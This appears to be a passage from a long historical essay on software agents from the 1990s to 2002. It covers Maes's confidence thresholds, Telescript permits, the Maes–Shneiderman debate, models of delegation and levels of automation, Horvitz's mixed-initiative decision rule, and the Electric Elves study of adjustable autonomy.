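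By 1994 the agents could also draw on other people's agents. According to MIT News, an agent could ask others over a bulletin board what they would do in a given situation, and could learn which were good sources for which kind of information.

### When to suggest and when to act

Suppose the user has just read a message from a mailing list about interfaces. The agent finds the most similar messages in its memory, for example the nearest five. The distance between two messages is a weighted sum of the differences between their features. Both the differences and the weights come from the user's behaviour. Two senders are close together if the user has tended to treat their messages alike, and a feature gets more weight if it has predicted the user's actions well.

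The numbers that follow are illustrative. The most similar message in memory went to the same mailing list but came from a different sender. If the two senders differ by 0.5, the weight for senders is 0.4 and everything else matches, the distance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The other four messages are further away.

| Remembered message | What the user did with it | Distance from the new message |
|---|---|---|
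| Nearest | Filed it under "Interfaces" | 0.2 |
| Second | Filed it under "Interfaces" | 0.25 |
| Third | Filed it under "Interfaces" | 0.5 |
| Fourth | Deleted it | 0.8 |
| Fifth | Deleted it | 1.0 |

To score an action, the agent takes 1 divided by the distance for each message that the user treated that way, and adds up the results. Filing scores 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 and deleting scores 1.25 + 1 = 2.25, so the agent predicts that the user will file the new message. It then calculates how confident to be:

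confidence = (1 − (d₁ ÷ n₁) ÷ (d₂ ÷ n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂) ÷ N

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest message with the predicted action, d₂ is the distance to the nearest message with any other action, and N is the number of messages compared, which is five. The agent counts only messages within a maximum distance, separating those with the predicted action (n₁) from those with any other action (n₂). A maximum of 0.9 excludes the fifth message, which leaves three with filing as the action and one with a different action. The confidence is (1 − (0.2 ÷ 3) ÷ (0.8 ÷ 1)) × 4 ÷ 5, or about 0.73. The agent treats a negative result as zero.

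The user sets two confidence thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action, and above the higher "do-it" threshold, it carries out the action without asking. If the thresholds for filing are 0.5 and 0.9 and the agent's confidence is 0.73, it suggests filing the message. When the user accepts, the agent adds the message to its memory.

A reply to the message just filed arrives the next day. Its distance from that message is 0.1, and the first four distances in the table still apply. Four of the five nearest messages now support filing, one does not, and all five are within the maximum distance. The confidence rises to (1 − (0.1 ÷ 4) ÷ (0.8 ÷ 1)) × 5 ÷ 5, or about 0.97, so the agent files the reply by itself and lists the action in a report that the user can read at any time.

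Users could set different thresholds for different actions, and Maes and Kozierok suggested higher do-it thresholds for those harder to reverse. Since the formula never gives more than 1, a user who sets the do-it threshold for deleting at 1 ensures that the agent always asks before it deletes anything. The user thus retains precise authority, deciding for each action when the agent only makes suggestions and when it acts on its own.

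The confidence figure reflects only how consistently the user has behaved in similar cases, not how much harm a mistake would do, so the user has to allow for that harm when setting the thresholds. Researchers later worked out how to calculate such thresholds from how harmful each kind of error would be. The agent can also be wrong despite a high confidence figure when its features leave out something important. For example, a calendar agent might decline a routine-looking invitation to a meeting at which the user's job is at stake.

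Maes and Kozierok reported tests in which seven calendar agents worked through several months' worth of invitations and scheduling problems for simulated users. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. Confidence thresholds work only if there is such a difference, because an agent that was equally confident in its mistakes would automate them too. But real users, unlike simulated ones, can get annoyed, change jobs or forget to check the report. Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning down, and had only begun to try the calendar agent in their own office. The tests therefore provide some evidence of the agent's competence but very little about whether people would trust it.

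### Telescript and the travelling agent

Agents written in Telescript, a programming language from the Californian company General Magic, carried written limits instead of learning from experience what their users would allow. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) presents the system as a response to growing public networks and to new consumer electronics such as "personal intelligent communicators".

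Programs on separate computers usually exchange messages over a network, but a Telescript agent travelled to the other computer and did its work there. When the agent executed the instruction "go", its computer suspended it, encoded its state and sent it to the other computer, which resumed it where it had left off. *Info on Telescript*, a 1994 summary, adds that each agent carried an identity and an "owning authority", which named whoever was responsible for it.

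Each agent also had a permit. *More crypto in real life* (1994), a mailing list post, describes two kinds of capability that the permit granted. The first was the right to use certain instructions, such as those that let an agent copy itself. The second was a set of limits on the agent's lifetime, size and spending. Spending was measured in "teleclicks", and a site might charge an agent 30 of them for access to a resource. The permit took effect when the user created the agent, and the agent had to renegotiate it when entering a computer under a different authority. The limits protected users from paying for a badly written agent that ran out of control, and protected computer operators from malicious agents.

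In its 1995 prospectus for investors, General Magic described a user called Chris who needs to fly to Boston. *Back to the Future*, a recollection from inside the company by spellboundproductions, goes through the steps. Chris gives the agent his travel dates, a Visa card number and his airline preferences. The agent travels to an airline's "place" in an electronic marketplace, meets the airline's agent there, books the flight and receives a confirmation number. Before it returns, it creates a second, smaller agent, which also has Chris's authority and stays dormant in the network.

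Chris's agent is a delegate in nearly every respect. It acts for a known person in dealings with a third party, within limits he has set. The permit is also closer to a mandate than network management's access policies were, because it restricts the agent itself. It sets a maximum lifetime that even a lost agent eventually reaches, which partly addresses Franklin and Graesser's worry about agents that nobody can call back.

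General Magic also considered how agents should deal with unfamiliar agents. In a patent by White, Helgeson and Steedman, the place where two agents meet must ensure that either both receive a reference to the other or neither does, so neither can contact the other without being reachable itself.

But a permit could cover only part of what a principal wanted. It could stop the agent from spending too much, but not from booking a cheap flight that landed at four in the morning. Such preferences had to be written into the agent's program, and the computers it visited could not check whether it followed them.

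### Autonomy and authority on one scale

In a 1995 white paper on its plans for intelligent agents, which Bradshaw quotes in his introduction to *Software Agents*, IBM defined *agency* as the degree of "autonomy and authority vested in the agent". At the lowest level, an agent runs while its user does something else. It has more agency if it represents the user in some way, and still more if it deals with other programs, services or agents. IBM rated intelligence and mobility on separate scales.

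An agent can have "vested" authority only if somebody has given it some. Autonomy and authority need not rise together, which is the drawback of putting them on a single scale. Letizia, an agent from Maes's laboratory, read ahead on the web while its user looked at a page. If the user had visited many pages on scuba diving, it might point out a link that led to more of them. Letizia ran by itself for as long as the user browsed, but it had authority only to make suggestions. Chris's agent had the authority to spend his money, and would have had just as much authority if General Magic had made it wait for his approval of each flight.

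Henry Lieberman, who built Letizia, saw a similar confusion in the word "agent". *Autonomous Interface Agents* (Lieberman, 1997) distinguishes interface agents, which help a person operate a program, from autonomous agents, which act without the user's intervention while the user is idle or doing something else. Many agents were only one or the other, but people called both "agents".

Kasbah, a marketplace for second-hand books and CDs also from Maes's laboratory, gave its agents both authority and discretion. A seller might tell an agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, go no lower than $9, finish within two months, and hold out for a high price until near the end. Within these limits, the agent negotiated with buyers or their agents, doing an estate agent's job on a very small scale. By 1997 Maes's group had tried Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing a trial for 15,000 at MIT.

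### Control and predictability

Maes and Shneiderman debated in public in January and March 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. *Direct manipulation* was Shneiderman's term for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect at once and can undo it, such as by dragging a file into a folder. According to a press release for the March conference (CHI 97, 1997), his side argued that agents work autonomously but most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

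In *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article for a general audience, Maes had predicted that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation". By 1997 she called the two complementary, as she and Kozierok had in 1993. She said users would still need good interfaces because no agent could predict every film they might want to see, and they had to be able to bypass the agent.

Shneiderman wanted programs to show people more information and let them explore it themselves. His best example was a chart of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland, which plotted their ages against the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Some odd lines on the chart looked like a programming error. His team clicked on them and found a group of young people whom police in one county had brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. He doubted that anyone could program an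 agent to anticipate everything a person can spot in a tenth of a second.

Maes replied that Shneiderman worked with professionals and well-organised data, whereas her users might spend a couple of hours a week on the web. She said the web was too disorderly and changed too quickly to plot on a chart. She added that people don't want to do some jobs themselves, and that she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it.

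This is a good defence of delegating chores, but it does not answer Shneiderman's example. The officials in Maryland had not known what to look for, so an agent like Maes's, which predicts a user's actions from past ones, would have had no relevant actions to learn from.

Maes accepted that delegation means giving up some control, and she defended leaving the choice of method to the agent. A driver tells a mechanic what to repair without knowing exactly how he will do it, and Maes was content with that if the result was satisfactory and saved her time.

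Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point and accepted programs that adapt "below the table", as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, provided that what the user sees remains predictable. He put Firefly in this category. The website, from a company that Maes had co-founded, recommended music and films by comparing its users' tastes. The concession doesn't extend to an agent that files messages by itself, because the user sees that a message has moved.

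When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman answered that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped. Maes said that she had deliberately worked on tasks where errors do little harm, because agents that are always right would be very hard to make. That is reasonable for Letizia, since suggesting the wrong web page does little harm. But *Intelligent Software* had also anticipated agents with authority to shop for people and represent them in their absence, where mistakes would do more harm.

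### Who answers for the agent

Shneiderman called responsibility the central issue. He argued that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" weakens responsibility, and cited newspaper articles that blamed the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. He objected to humanlike on-screen characters for the same reason, and welcomed what he saw as a change of mind in Maes, who had once written that agents would appear as living entities with animated faces.

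Maes replied that Shneiderman was quoting her group's work on animated characters, not software agents. But the sentence he quoted comes from *Intelligent Software*, which is about software agents. Her group's 1993 calendar agent also had a cartoon face, which looked surprised when the user rejected a suggestion. She was right, though, that her more recent agents, such as the one in Firefly, were mostly invisible, and she agreed with Shneiderman that invisible agents had been the most successful.

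In 1995 Maes listed whether users should be responsible for what their agents do as an open question. By the time of the debate she thought they should, because the software runs on their behalf and they have delegated the task to it. She did not see why the problem was specific to agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treated responsibility in much the same way two years after the debate.

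But Shneiderman wanted people to understand and control a program so that they could take responsibility for what it did. Maes said who should be held responsible for a mistake, but not whether that person had a real chance to prevent it. An incident at the March debate shows how hard this can be to judge. Alan Wexelblat took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had called a sort of agent. Almost all of them were out of focus because Wexelblat had not known where to aim the camera. Shneiderman divided the responsibility between himself, for giving poor instructions, Wexelblat, as the user, and perhaps the manufacturer, for a camera that gave too little feedback.

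Maes and Shneiderman were closer to agreement at the end of their debate than at the start. Maes had concluded that users must understand their agents and never feel out of control, and Shneiderman said he might have written her slide himself. He also asked for studies of real people doing real tasks. Neither cited an experiment comparing how people did the same task with and without an agent, so they clarified their disagreement but could not show who was right about users.

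### People who adapt to their agents

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a different problem that better interfaces would not solve. In *My Problem with Agents*, he feared that people would gradually adjust their lives to make agents look clever. Novices already blamed themselves when a computer was hard to use, he wrote, and many people arranged their finances to suit the crude databases that calculate credit ratings. An agent might seem smart because its user had simplified herself to fit its categories. In a second essay, *Agents of Alienation*, he gave the example of someone interested in Balinese ritual, whom an agent classes as interested in travel and directs to a travel game show.

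In the debate with Shneiderman, Maes answered a related objection, that agents make their users dumb. She accepted that someone who never repairs a car never learns how, but said this was fine as long as help was available, because the person could learn other things instead. Her answer addresses lost skills, but Lanier was more concerned that people's tastes would change without their noticing, and no similar help is available for that.

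His essays offer no measurements, and the credit ratings are an analogy, but the design of Maes's mail agent gives his concern some support. The agent's confidence rises when the user treats similar messages in the same way and falls when she doesn't, so a user who wants more automation has a reason to become more predictable. It is unclear whether people would change their habits for a mail program. In remarks recorded by Edge, Maes described a possible alternative in which agents need not be smart themselves but let people benefit from what others have already worked out. Firefly did this with taste in music. This approach would make the agent less reliant on one person's habits, but a listener with unusual taste might get recommendations suited to a more typical one.

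Lanier also expected advertisers to study how agents worked to attract them, "like flowers wooing bees". The user would still set the goal and the agent would choose the means, but advertisers would influence that choice. Ordinary people would not know how the agents worked, so agents would overlook them. He thought this would matter most when agents chose medicines or a child's education.

### The user's own autonomy

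In *User Autonomy* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum were more interested in how autonomous a program leaves its user than in how autonomous the program is. They define autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by "one's own reasons, desires, and goals". Their example is a colleague who installed a video-conferencing system and then found that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. He fixed an index card over the lens and sewed a felt bag for the microphone.

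Researchers were already judging agents by criteria such as competence, reliability and trust. In *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) proposed adding user autonomy. Their framework covers four ways a system can reduce it. The system may lack a capability the user needs, such as an off switch, or have the capability but be too complicated for her to use it. It may also hide information about how it works, or give her false information.

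Hidden information is the hardest of these problems for learning agents. A mail filter may delete the right messages nearly every time without its user knowing how it chooses them. Maes and Kozierok addressed this by having the agent explain an action by pointing to similar cases in which the user had done the same. Friedman and Nissenbaum saw some value in such explanations, but objected that the rules behind a recommendation remain hidden, so the user cannot easily check whether the agent is following her principles.

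The objection applies only partly to the mail agent, which has no hidden rules because Maes and Kozierok deliberately kept individual examples instead of turning them into general rules. But the user doesn't see the weights that determine which old messages count as similar. She can correct a wrong action when she finds it in the report, but predicting what the agent will do next week from a list of examples is harder.

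On this view, a program can be highly autonomous without reducing its user's autonomy. Someone who hands her scheduling to a program to gain time for work she cares about is pursuing her own goals, even if she no longer chooses the time of each meeting. Friedman and Nissenbaum also accepted that designers must sometimes restrict users, such as for safety, so they did not think more user control was always better.

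### What became of the products

Assistants marketed as personalities did badly. Microsoft's Bob, which surrounded home users with cartoon helpers, had already failed when Shneiderman mentioned it in the debate. Maes's mail agent, Maxims, worked with the popular mail program Eudora. In 1995 she said she suspected it would become a product within two years, according to Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet. Most people went on to use mail programs that relied mainly on rules written by users and, later, on spam filters, with no do-it threshold to set.

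The success of the web hurt Telescript. A travelling agent needs computers that will run it, and most companies preferred to put up a website that any browser could read. Pen-Based Computing (1995) reported that White, who a year earlier had spent most of his time explaining what an agent was, now discussed agents in the context of the web. AT&T closed PersonaLink, a messaging service it had built on Telescript, in 1996, and General Magic went out of business in 2002.

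Firefly lasted longer, and Microsoft acquired it in 1998, according to Elon University's biography of Maes. Its method of recommending things by comparing people's tastes became common on shopping sites. The company was originally called Agents, Inc., but when Shneiderman searched the Firefly website before the debate, he could not find the word "agents" in its description of the system.

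## 1998 to 2003: Formal accounts of delegation and shared control

Maes let each user set thresholds for trusting an agent, and General Magic wrote an agent's limits into its permit. Neither approach offered a general way to describe how much a person hands over when she delegates a task, or how much she should. Around the turn of the century, several researchers tried to state both questions precisely. Engineers working on underwater vehicles had made an earlier attempt.

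### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles remotely, especially the vehicles' arms and sensors. Deep water was dangerous for divers, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs there by itself. Engineers could instead use *supervisory control*, in which a person gives instructions and watches while a computer runs the machine for short periods. The person and the computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* it when one hands the task over completely and may later take it back.

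SUPERMAN, an experimental manipulator system at MIT, traded control between a human operator and a computer. In one sample program, the arm gripped a nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the arm met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm repeated the turn. Once the nut was free, the computer returned control to the operator, who could also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

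The best-known part of the 1978 report is a scale with ten levels, given here in the form that became standard later:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to object, and then acts.
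7. The computer acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and reports only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Maes's mail agent could change level from one message to the next. It was at level 5 when it suggested filing a message and at about level 8 when it filed one by itself, since the user could look up what it had done.

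The main objection to a single scale is that it combines several different things into one number. The lower levels concern who thinks of the options, the middle levels concern who gives permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern only what the person learns afterwards. Letizia, which read ahead on the web and pointed out promising links, would be at level 4. A program that recommended a link after its user had found and typed in all the candidates would also be at level 4, although it would save the user far less work.

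Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, answered this objection by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer rates each stage separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. On this scale, Letizia is highly automated in the first two stages, slightly automated in the third and fully manual in the fourth. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge any combination first by its effects on the people involved, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and second by its reliability and the consequences of bad decisions.

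Four ratings describe a system better than one, but it is doubtful that they predict its operators' behavior well. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed about the evidence with the engineer David Kaber, to whose critique they were replying. They thought such models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real-life observations.

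The scales also tend to suggest that more automation must mean less human control. SUPERMAN could do a whole job unaided, yet the operator could take over immediately by pulling the stick. Only level 6 mentions a chance to stop the computer before it acts, and rating four stages doesn't add a measure of how much authority the operator keeps.

Another limit is that the ratings measure only how much of the job is left for the person. A plain thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, selects "on" or "off" and works the switch, so it is fully automatic at all four stages, even though it has no real choice to make.

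### Weak, mild and strong delegation

Cristiano Castelfranchi, the psychologist whose idea of control had become part of the weak notion of agency, worked with Rino Falcone in Rome on what it means to delegate a task. Their first argument for a theory of delegation, in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), is that one of the most relevant notions of "agent", the delegate sense, depends on the ideas of "task" and "on behalf of". They also propose to base autonomy on kinds and levels of delegation.

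A symposium at Stanford in March 1999 addressed *adjustable autonomy*, in which control over a decision can pass between a person and a program while the task runs. Falcone and Castelfranchi offered their theory there as a foundation for adjustable autonomy, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. In their terms, a client delegates a task to a contractor. They define a task as an action paired with the result it should produce, although the client may not know which action will produce that result.

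Their theory has three strengths of delegation, which the house sale can illustrate. In *weak delegation*, the client relies on something the contractor will do anyway, and the contractor does not need to know this. For example, the owner may count on a talkative neighbour to spread the news that the house is for sale. The owner wants the news to spread, believes that the neighbour can and will spread it in time, and prefers to leave it to him. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat these attitudes as trust. The owner then decides to rely on the neighbour, making his gossip part of the plan instead of spreading the news personally.

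In *mild delegation*, the client also causes the action, but without asking for it, for example by mentioning the sale to the neighbour. *Strong delegation*, which the 1999 paper calls strict, requires an agreement, such as the one between the owner and the estate agent. Both know that the owner is relying on the agent, who is committed to doing the job for the owner.

Only strong delegation resembles what a principal does when appointing a delegate. Weak delegation can exist entirely in the client's mind, and the contractor need not have a mind, so it would also cover Luck and d'Inverno's coffee cup. Strong delegation has the consent on both sides that the common law requires, but the formula for delegation includes only a client, a contractor and a task. It leaves out the third party (the buyer) and whether the agent can bind the owner to a sale. Strong delegation also requires a contractor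 with beliefs and commitments, so applying it to a program means ascribing mental states to that program, as Shoham did.

### Open tasks and discretion

A task is *closed* if the client specifies it completely and *open* if the client leaves some of it out. "Put this photograph in Friday's newspaper" is nearly closed, while "sell the house for at least £400,000" is very open. The client may also leave the timing open, as in "lower the price if it becomes necessary", and the contractor must then decide whether and when the condition holds. A standing instruction to keep a kitchen stocked leaves open both what to do and when to do it.

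An open task requires discretion because the client has left the contractor to find actions that will produce the result and, if there are several possibilities, choose among them. Whoever delegates an open task therefore also delegates some searching, planning or choosing, even if the request doesn't mention it. Falcone and Castelfranchi define the contractor's *discretion* as the fact that the client has delegated some decision about the task. An owner who says "sell the house" but insists on choosing every photograph has closed that part of the task.

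Falcone and Castelfranchi think lack of knowledge is a more important reason for clients to leave tasks open than saving effort. Often nobody can specify a task fully in advance, because doing it well depends on local and recent knowledge. The owner, for example, does not know who will come to the viewings or what they will ask. Even a closed task leaves a little open, since an autonomous contractor must at least monitor and adjust its own actions. The Advice Taker's instruction to walk from the desk to the car left the walker to work out how to get around the chairs.

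The client must also decide whether to check the result, leave the checking to the contractor, give it to somebody else or drop it. In this theory, the contractor's autonomy grows as the task becomes more open, the client gives up more of the checking, and more decisions pass to the contractor.

Delegation and autonomy grow together because the contractor gains each decision that the client hands over. This connection is true by definition, so no experiment could confirm or refute it. It also means that autonomy depends on the request. The same travel program has more autonomy when a traveller asks for "somewhere warm in March" than when he gives it a flight number.

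Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish three kinds of autonomy a contractor can have. *Executive autonomy* covers only carrying out a given plan, *planning autonomy* is discretion over means, and *goal autonomy* is having goals of its own. They deliberately leave out goal autonomy, so their analysis does not cover the factory robot with its own motivations.

The account has two weaknesses as a measure of autonomy. First, it measures what the contractor may decide, regardless of how well the contractor can decide it, so an incompetent program with a vague task counts as highly autonomous. Falcone and Castelfranchi respond that the client should judge separately whether to trust each of the contractor's abilities and, for example, take back the planning from a contractor that plans poorly. Second, the three dimensions have no common unit. A contractor with an open task and daily checks has more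 autonomy in one respect than a contractor with a closed task and no checks, and less in another, but the theory provides no way to tell which has more overall.

### Help beyond the request

A contractor with discretion may conclude that the client has asked for the wrong thing. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five kinds of help by how far the contractor departs from the request. In the table's examples, a traveller asks a program to book a particular flight to Lisbon for a meeting on Monday.

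| Kind of help | What the contractor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client asked | Books the flight |
| Overhelp | More than the client asked, without changing the plan | Also books a taxi from the airport |
| Critical help | Achieves the result in a different way | Finds that the airline is on strike and books another flight |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and does more | Books another flight and a taxi |
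| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client overlooked, in place of the task | Books nothing, because the meeting has moved online |

The traveller would probably welcome all of these if the program's information were correct. But the more a program decides for itself, the less likely it is to do exactly what the client expected. A change that looks like an improvement can interfere with parts of the client's plan that the contractor has no information about. If a colleague had booked the seat next to the traveller's, for instance, changing the flight would separate them. The contractor may also wrongly predict what its action will achieve. Even when the contractor is right, a conflict can arise if its role does not entitle it to change the task.

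Falcone and Castelfranchi call these conflicts collaborative because they arise from an attempt to help. Their classification makes it easier for a client and a contractor to agree beforehand on how much initiative is welcome. It does not settle whether a program should go ahead in a particular case when the program can only guess what the client wants.

### When to act without asking

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for that decision. Supporters of agents and supporters of direct manipulation were in dispute, and Eric Horvitz, of Microsoft Research, wanted to combine the two approaches. His test program, LookOut, worked with the Outlook mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It had been trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.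 If it acted, it looked for a date and time in the message and filled in an appointment, which she could edit.

Call the action A and the user's possible goal G, and let p be the probability that she has the goal, given the evidence in the message. There are four possible outcomes, each with a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user:

| | She has the goal | She does not have the goal |
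|---|---|---|
| The program acts | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) |
| The program does not act | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) |

The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

acting = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

not acting = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

The program should act when the first figure is higher. The threshold, which Horvitz calls p*, is the probability at which the two are equal. Setting them equal and collecting the terms gives

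p × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The first bracket is the *gain* from acting when she wants the action, and the second is the *loss* from acting when she does not. Solving for p gives

p* = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

Suppose that acting is worth 1 if she wants an appointment and 0 if she doesn't. Not acting is worth 0.4 if she wants one, because she can still make it herself, and 1 if she doesn't. Acting therefore gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 if she wants an appointment and loses 1 if she doesn't, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.6 + 1) = 0.625. At a probability of 0.7, acting is worth 0.7 and not acting is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58, so LookOut should act. At 0.5, acting is worth 0.5 and not acting is worth 0.7, so it should wait.

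The threshold changes with the situation. An unwanted appointment window does less harm on a large screen, where it covers less of what the user is reading. If this raises the utility of acting wrongly from 0 to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.6 and the threshold to 0.5. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm, and rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an interruption is then more harmful.

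The program can also ask the user what she wants. Asking is usually a little worse than doing what she wants, but much better than doing what she doesn't want. Suppose asking is worth 0.9 if she has the goal and 0.7 if she does not. Comparing asking with doing nothing, in the same way as before, gives a threshold of 0.3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375. Comparing acting with asking gives 0.7 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.875. LookOut should therefore do nothing if the probability that she has the goal is below 0.375, ask if it is between the two thresholds, and act if it is above 0.875. At 0.625, where acting and doing nothing were equally good, asking is clearly better. If questions annoyed the user enough, however, asking might never be the best choice.

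The two thresholds serve the same purpose as Maes's "tell-me" and "do-it" settings, but Horvitz derives them from the harm each mistake would do. LookOut's users could enter the utilities or set the thresholds directly. Even a threshold set directly implies a judgement about the utilities. If a user wants the program to ask unless it is 90 per cent sure, the implication is that a wrong action loses nine times as much as a right one gains, compared with asking.

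Horvitz also tried to limit the disruption from wrong guesses. If LookOut could not identify a day, it displayed the whole week in the calendar and let the user choose. If the user ignored its question, it waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then apologised and disappeared. Horvitz measured how long several people looked at messages before they started scheduling. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut adjusted the delay before its offers to match.

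The rule is mathematically sound, but its advice is reliable only when its inputs are accurate. A program that assigns a probability of 0.9 to guesses that are right half the time will act far too often, and Horvitz gives no figures for the accuracy of LookOut's probabilities. The four utilities also describe outcomes for one user at one moment, so they leave out other people who may be waiting for an answer and cases where the user never answers.

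### The Electric Elves

Those omissions mattered in an office where several people and their agents had to coordinate. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes in detail the Electric Elves, a group of agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reschedule a meeting if its user was late, volunteer the user to give a research presentation, order lunch and show the user's location on a web page. It reached people through workstations, mobile phones and Palm VII handheld computers, some of which had GPS receivers.

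Friday was a proxy, because it dealt with other people's Fridays for its user. It often lacked information about its user's location or intentions, but constant questions would have defeated its purpose. The first version learned by example, as Maes's agents had. It asked users what they wanted in various situations and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees (branching sets of rules), one to choose the action and the other to determine whether to ask first.

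When the rules said to ask, Friday waited for an answer for as long as it took. Other people arrived at meetings and wasted their time while an absent user's Friday waited. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday made the decision itself. With this change, they ran the system around the clock, and it made some serious mistakes:

- Milind Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the director of his division, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
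- David Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, without regard to the nuisance for everybody else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after the time limit had passed.

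The time limit ended the endless waiting by returning the decision to the program, even though the decision had already proved too hard for it. A longer limit would have kept people waiting again. The fifty delays were a different problem, because each delay was small and reasonable, and choosing one long delay instead would have required planning ahead.

### Planned transfers of control

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that continues until somebody decides. Some steps give control to a person or an agent, perhaps for a limited time. Others, written D, gain time by changing the arrangements with the rest of the team, for example by postponing a meeting. The faulty version followed H(5)A, which means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". A longer strategy, HDHA, means "ask the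 user, postpone the meeting, give the user more time, then let the agent decide".

The value of a strategy depends on the likely quality of each party's decision, how soon that party may answer, and how much the team loses by waiting or by a postponement. Suppose a user's decision about a meeting is worth 50 and Friday's is worth 15. The user has a 60 per cent chance of answering within five minutes, and the average loss from waiting is 2 if an answer comes and 5 if none does. Asking first, then acting if there is no answer, is worth 0.6 × (50 − 2) + 0.4 × (15 − 5) = 32.8, over twice as much as acting at once. If the chance of an answer were only 10 per cent and the losses were 8 and 20, asking first would be worth 0.1 × 42 + 0.9 × (−5) = −0.3, so Friday should act at once.

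Scerri and colleagues made the full calculation with a continuous range of answering times. In their experience, users took an average of five minutes to answer at a workstation and an hour on a Palm. The table shows the results for a small meeting in which the user takes an active part.

| Where the user is | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
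| In the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| At the meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |

The enormous losses are not measurements, because they come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. But whatever their size, the fact that they are losses explains why waiting indefinitely had failed. Postponing is slightly worthwhile when the user is in the office and will probably answer soon, but not when the user is away. For a large meeting at which an absent user would only listen, asking first is no better than acting at once.

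The calculation also shows that the best strategy depends on the situation. An agent should take control back when the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's better judgement. If that harm grows steadily and the user is always equally likely to answer, that point may never come, and a single handover to the user can then be best.

Friday had to choose a strategy while its user moved about and the time of the meeting approached. Scerri and colleagues used a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of what happens next and the reward or penalty. An algorithm computes the best action for every situation, taking later steps into account. The model for each meeting had 2,800 situations, mostly because it divided time very finely. The penalty for postponing depended on how many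 times the meeting had already been moved, and became infinite at the fourth postponement.

Users could also set limits, such as forbidding their Fridays to move meetings to lunchtime. Another rule could force Friday to ask its user five minutes before a meeting. If a rule prohibited a situation, the algorithm also removed earlier actions that might lead to it. These rules make Friday more like a delegate with a mandate, because they bound it even when its own calculation favoured something else. That calculation maximised the benefit to the whole team, so Friday represented its user in discussions with other agents while giving weight to the interests of everyone at the meeting, which an estate agent may not do for buyers.

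### Seven months with Friday

Ten people in the research group used the Elves heavily from June to December 2000, and their Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. People made the rest, so control passed both ways between agents and people. The agents also held seven auctions to find speakers for research meetings. They settled five on their own, and a person decided the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

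Scerri and colleagues report that after the change to planned strategies, the agents never repeated any of the four serious mistakes. Friday now asked before cancelling, because a wrong cancellation was so harmful, and chose one long postponement over many short ones. Its remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. This is good evidence that the new method avoided known failures in daily use. It is weaker evidence about how well the agents served people in general, because all three researchers were among the users and no similar group worked without agents for comparison. The share of delays that Friday made by itself also doesn't show how often those decisions were right.

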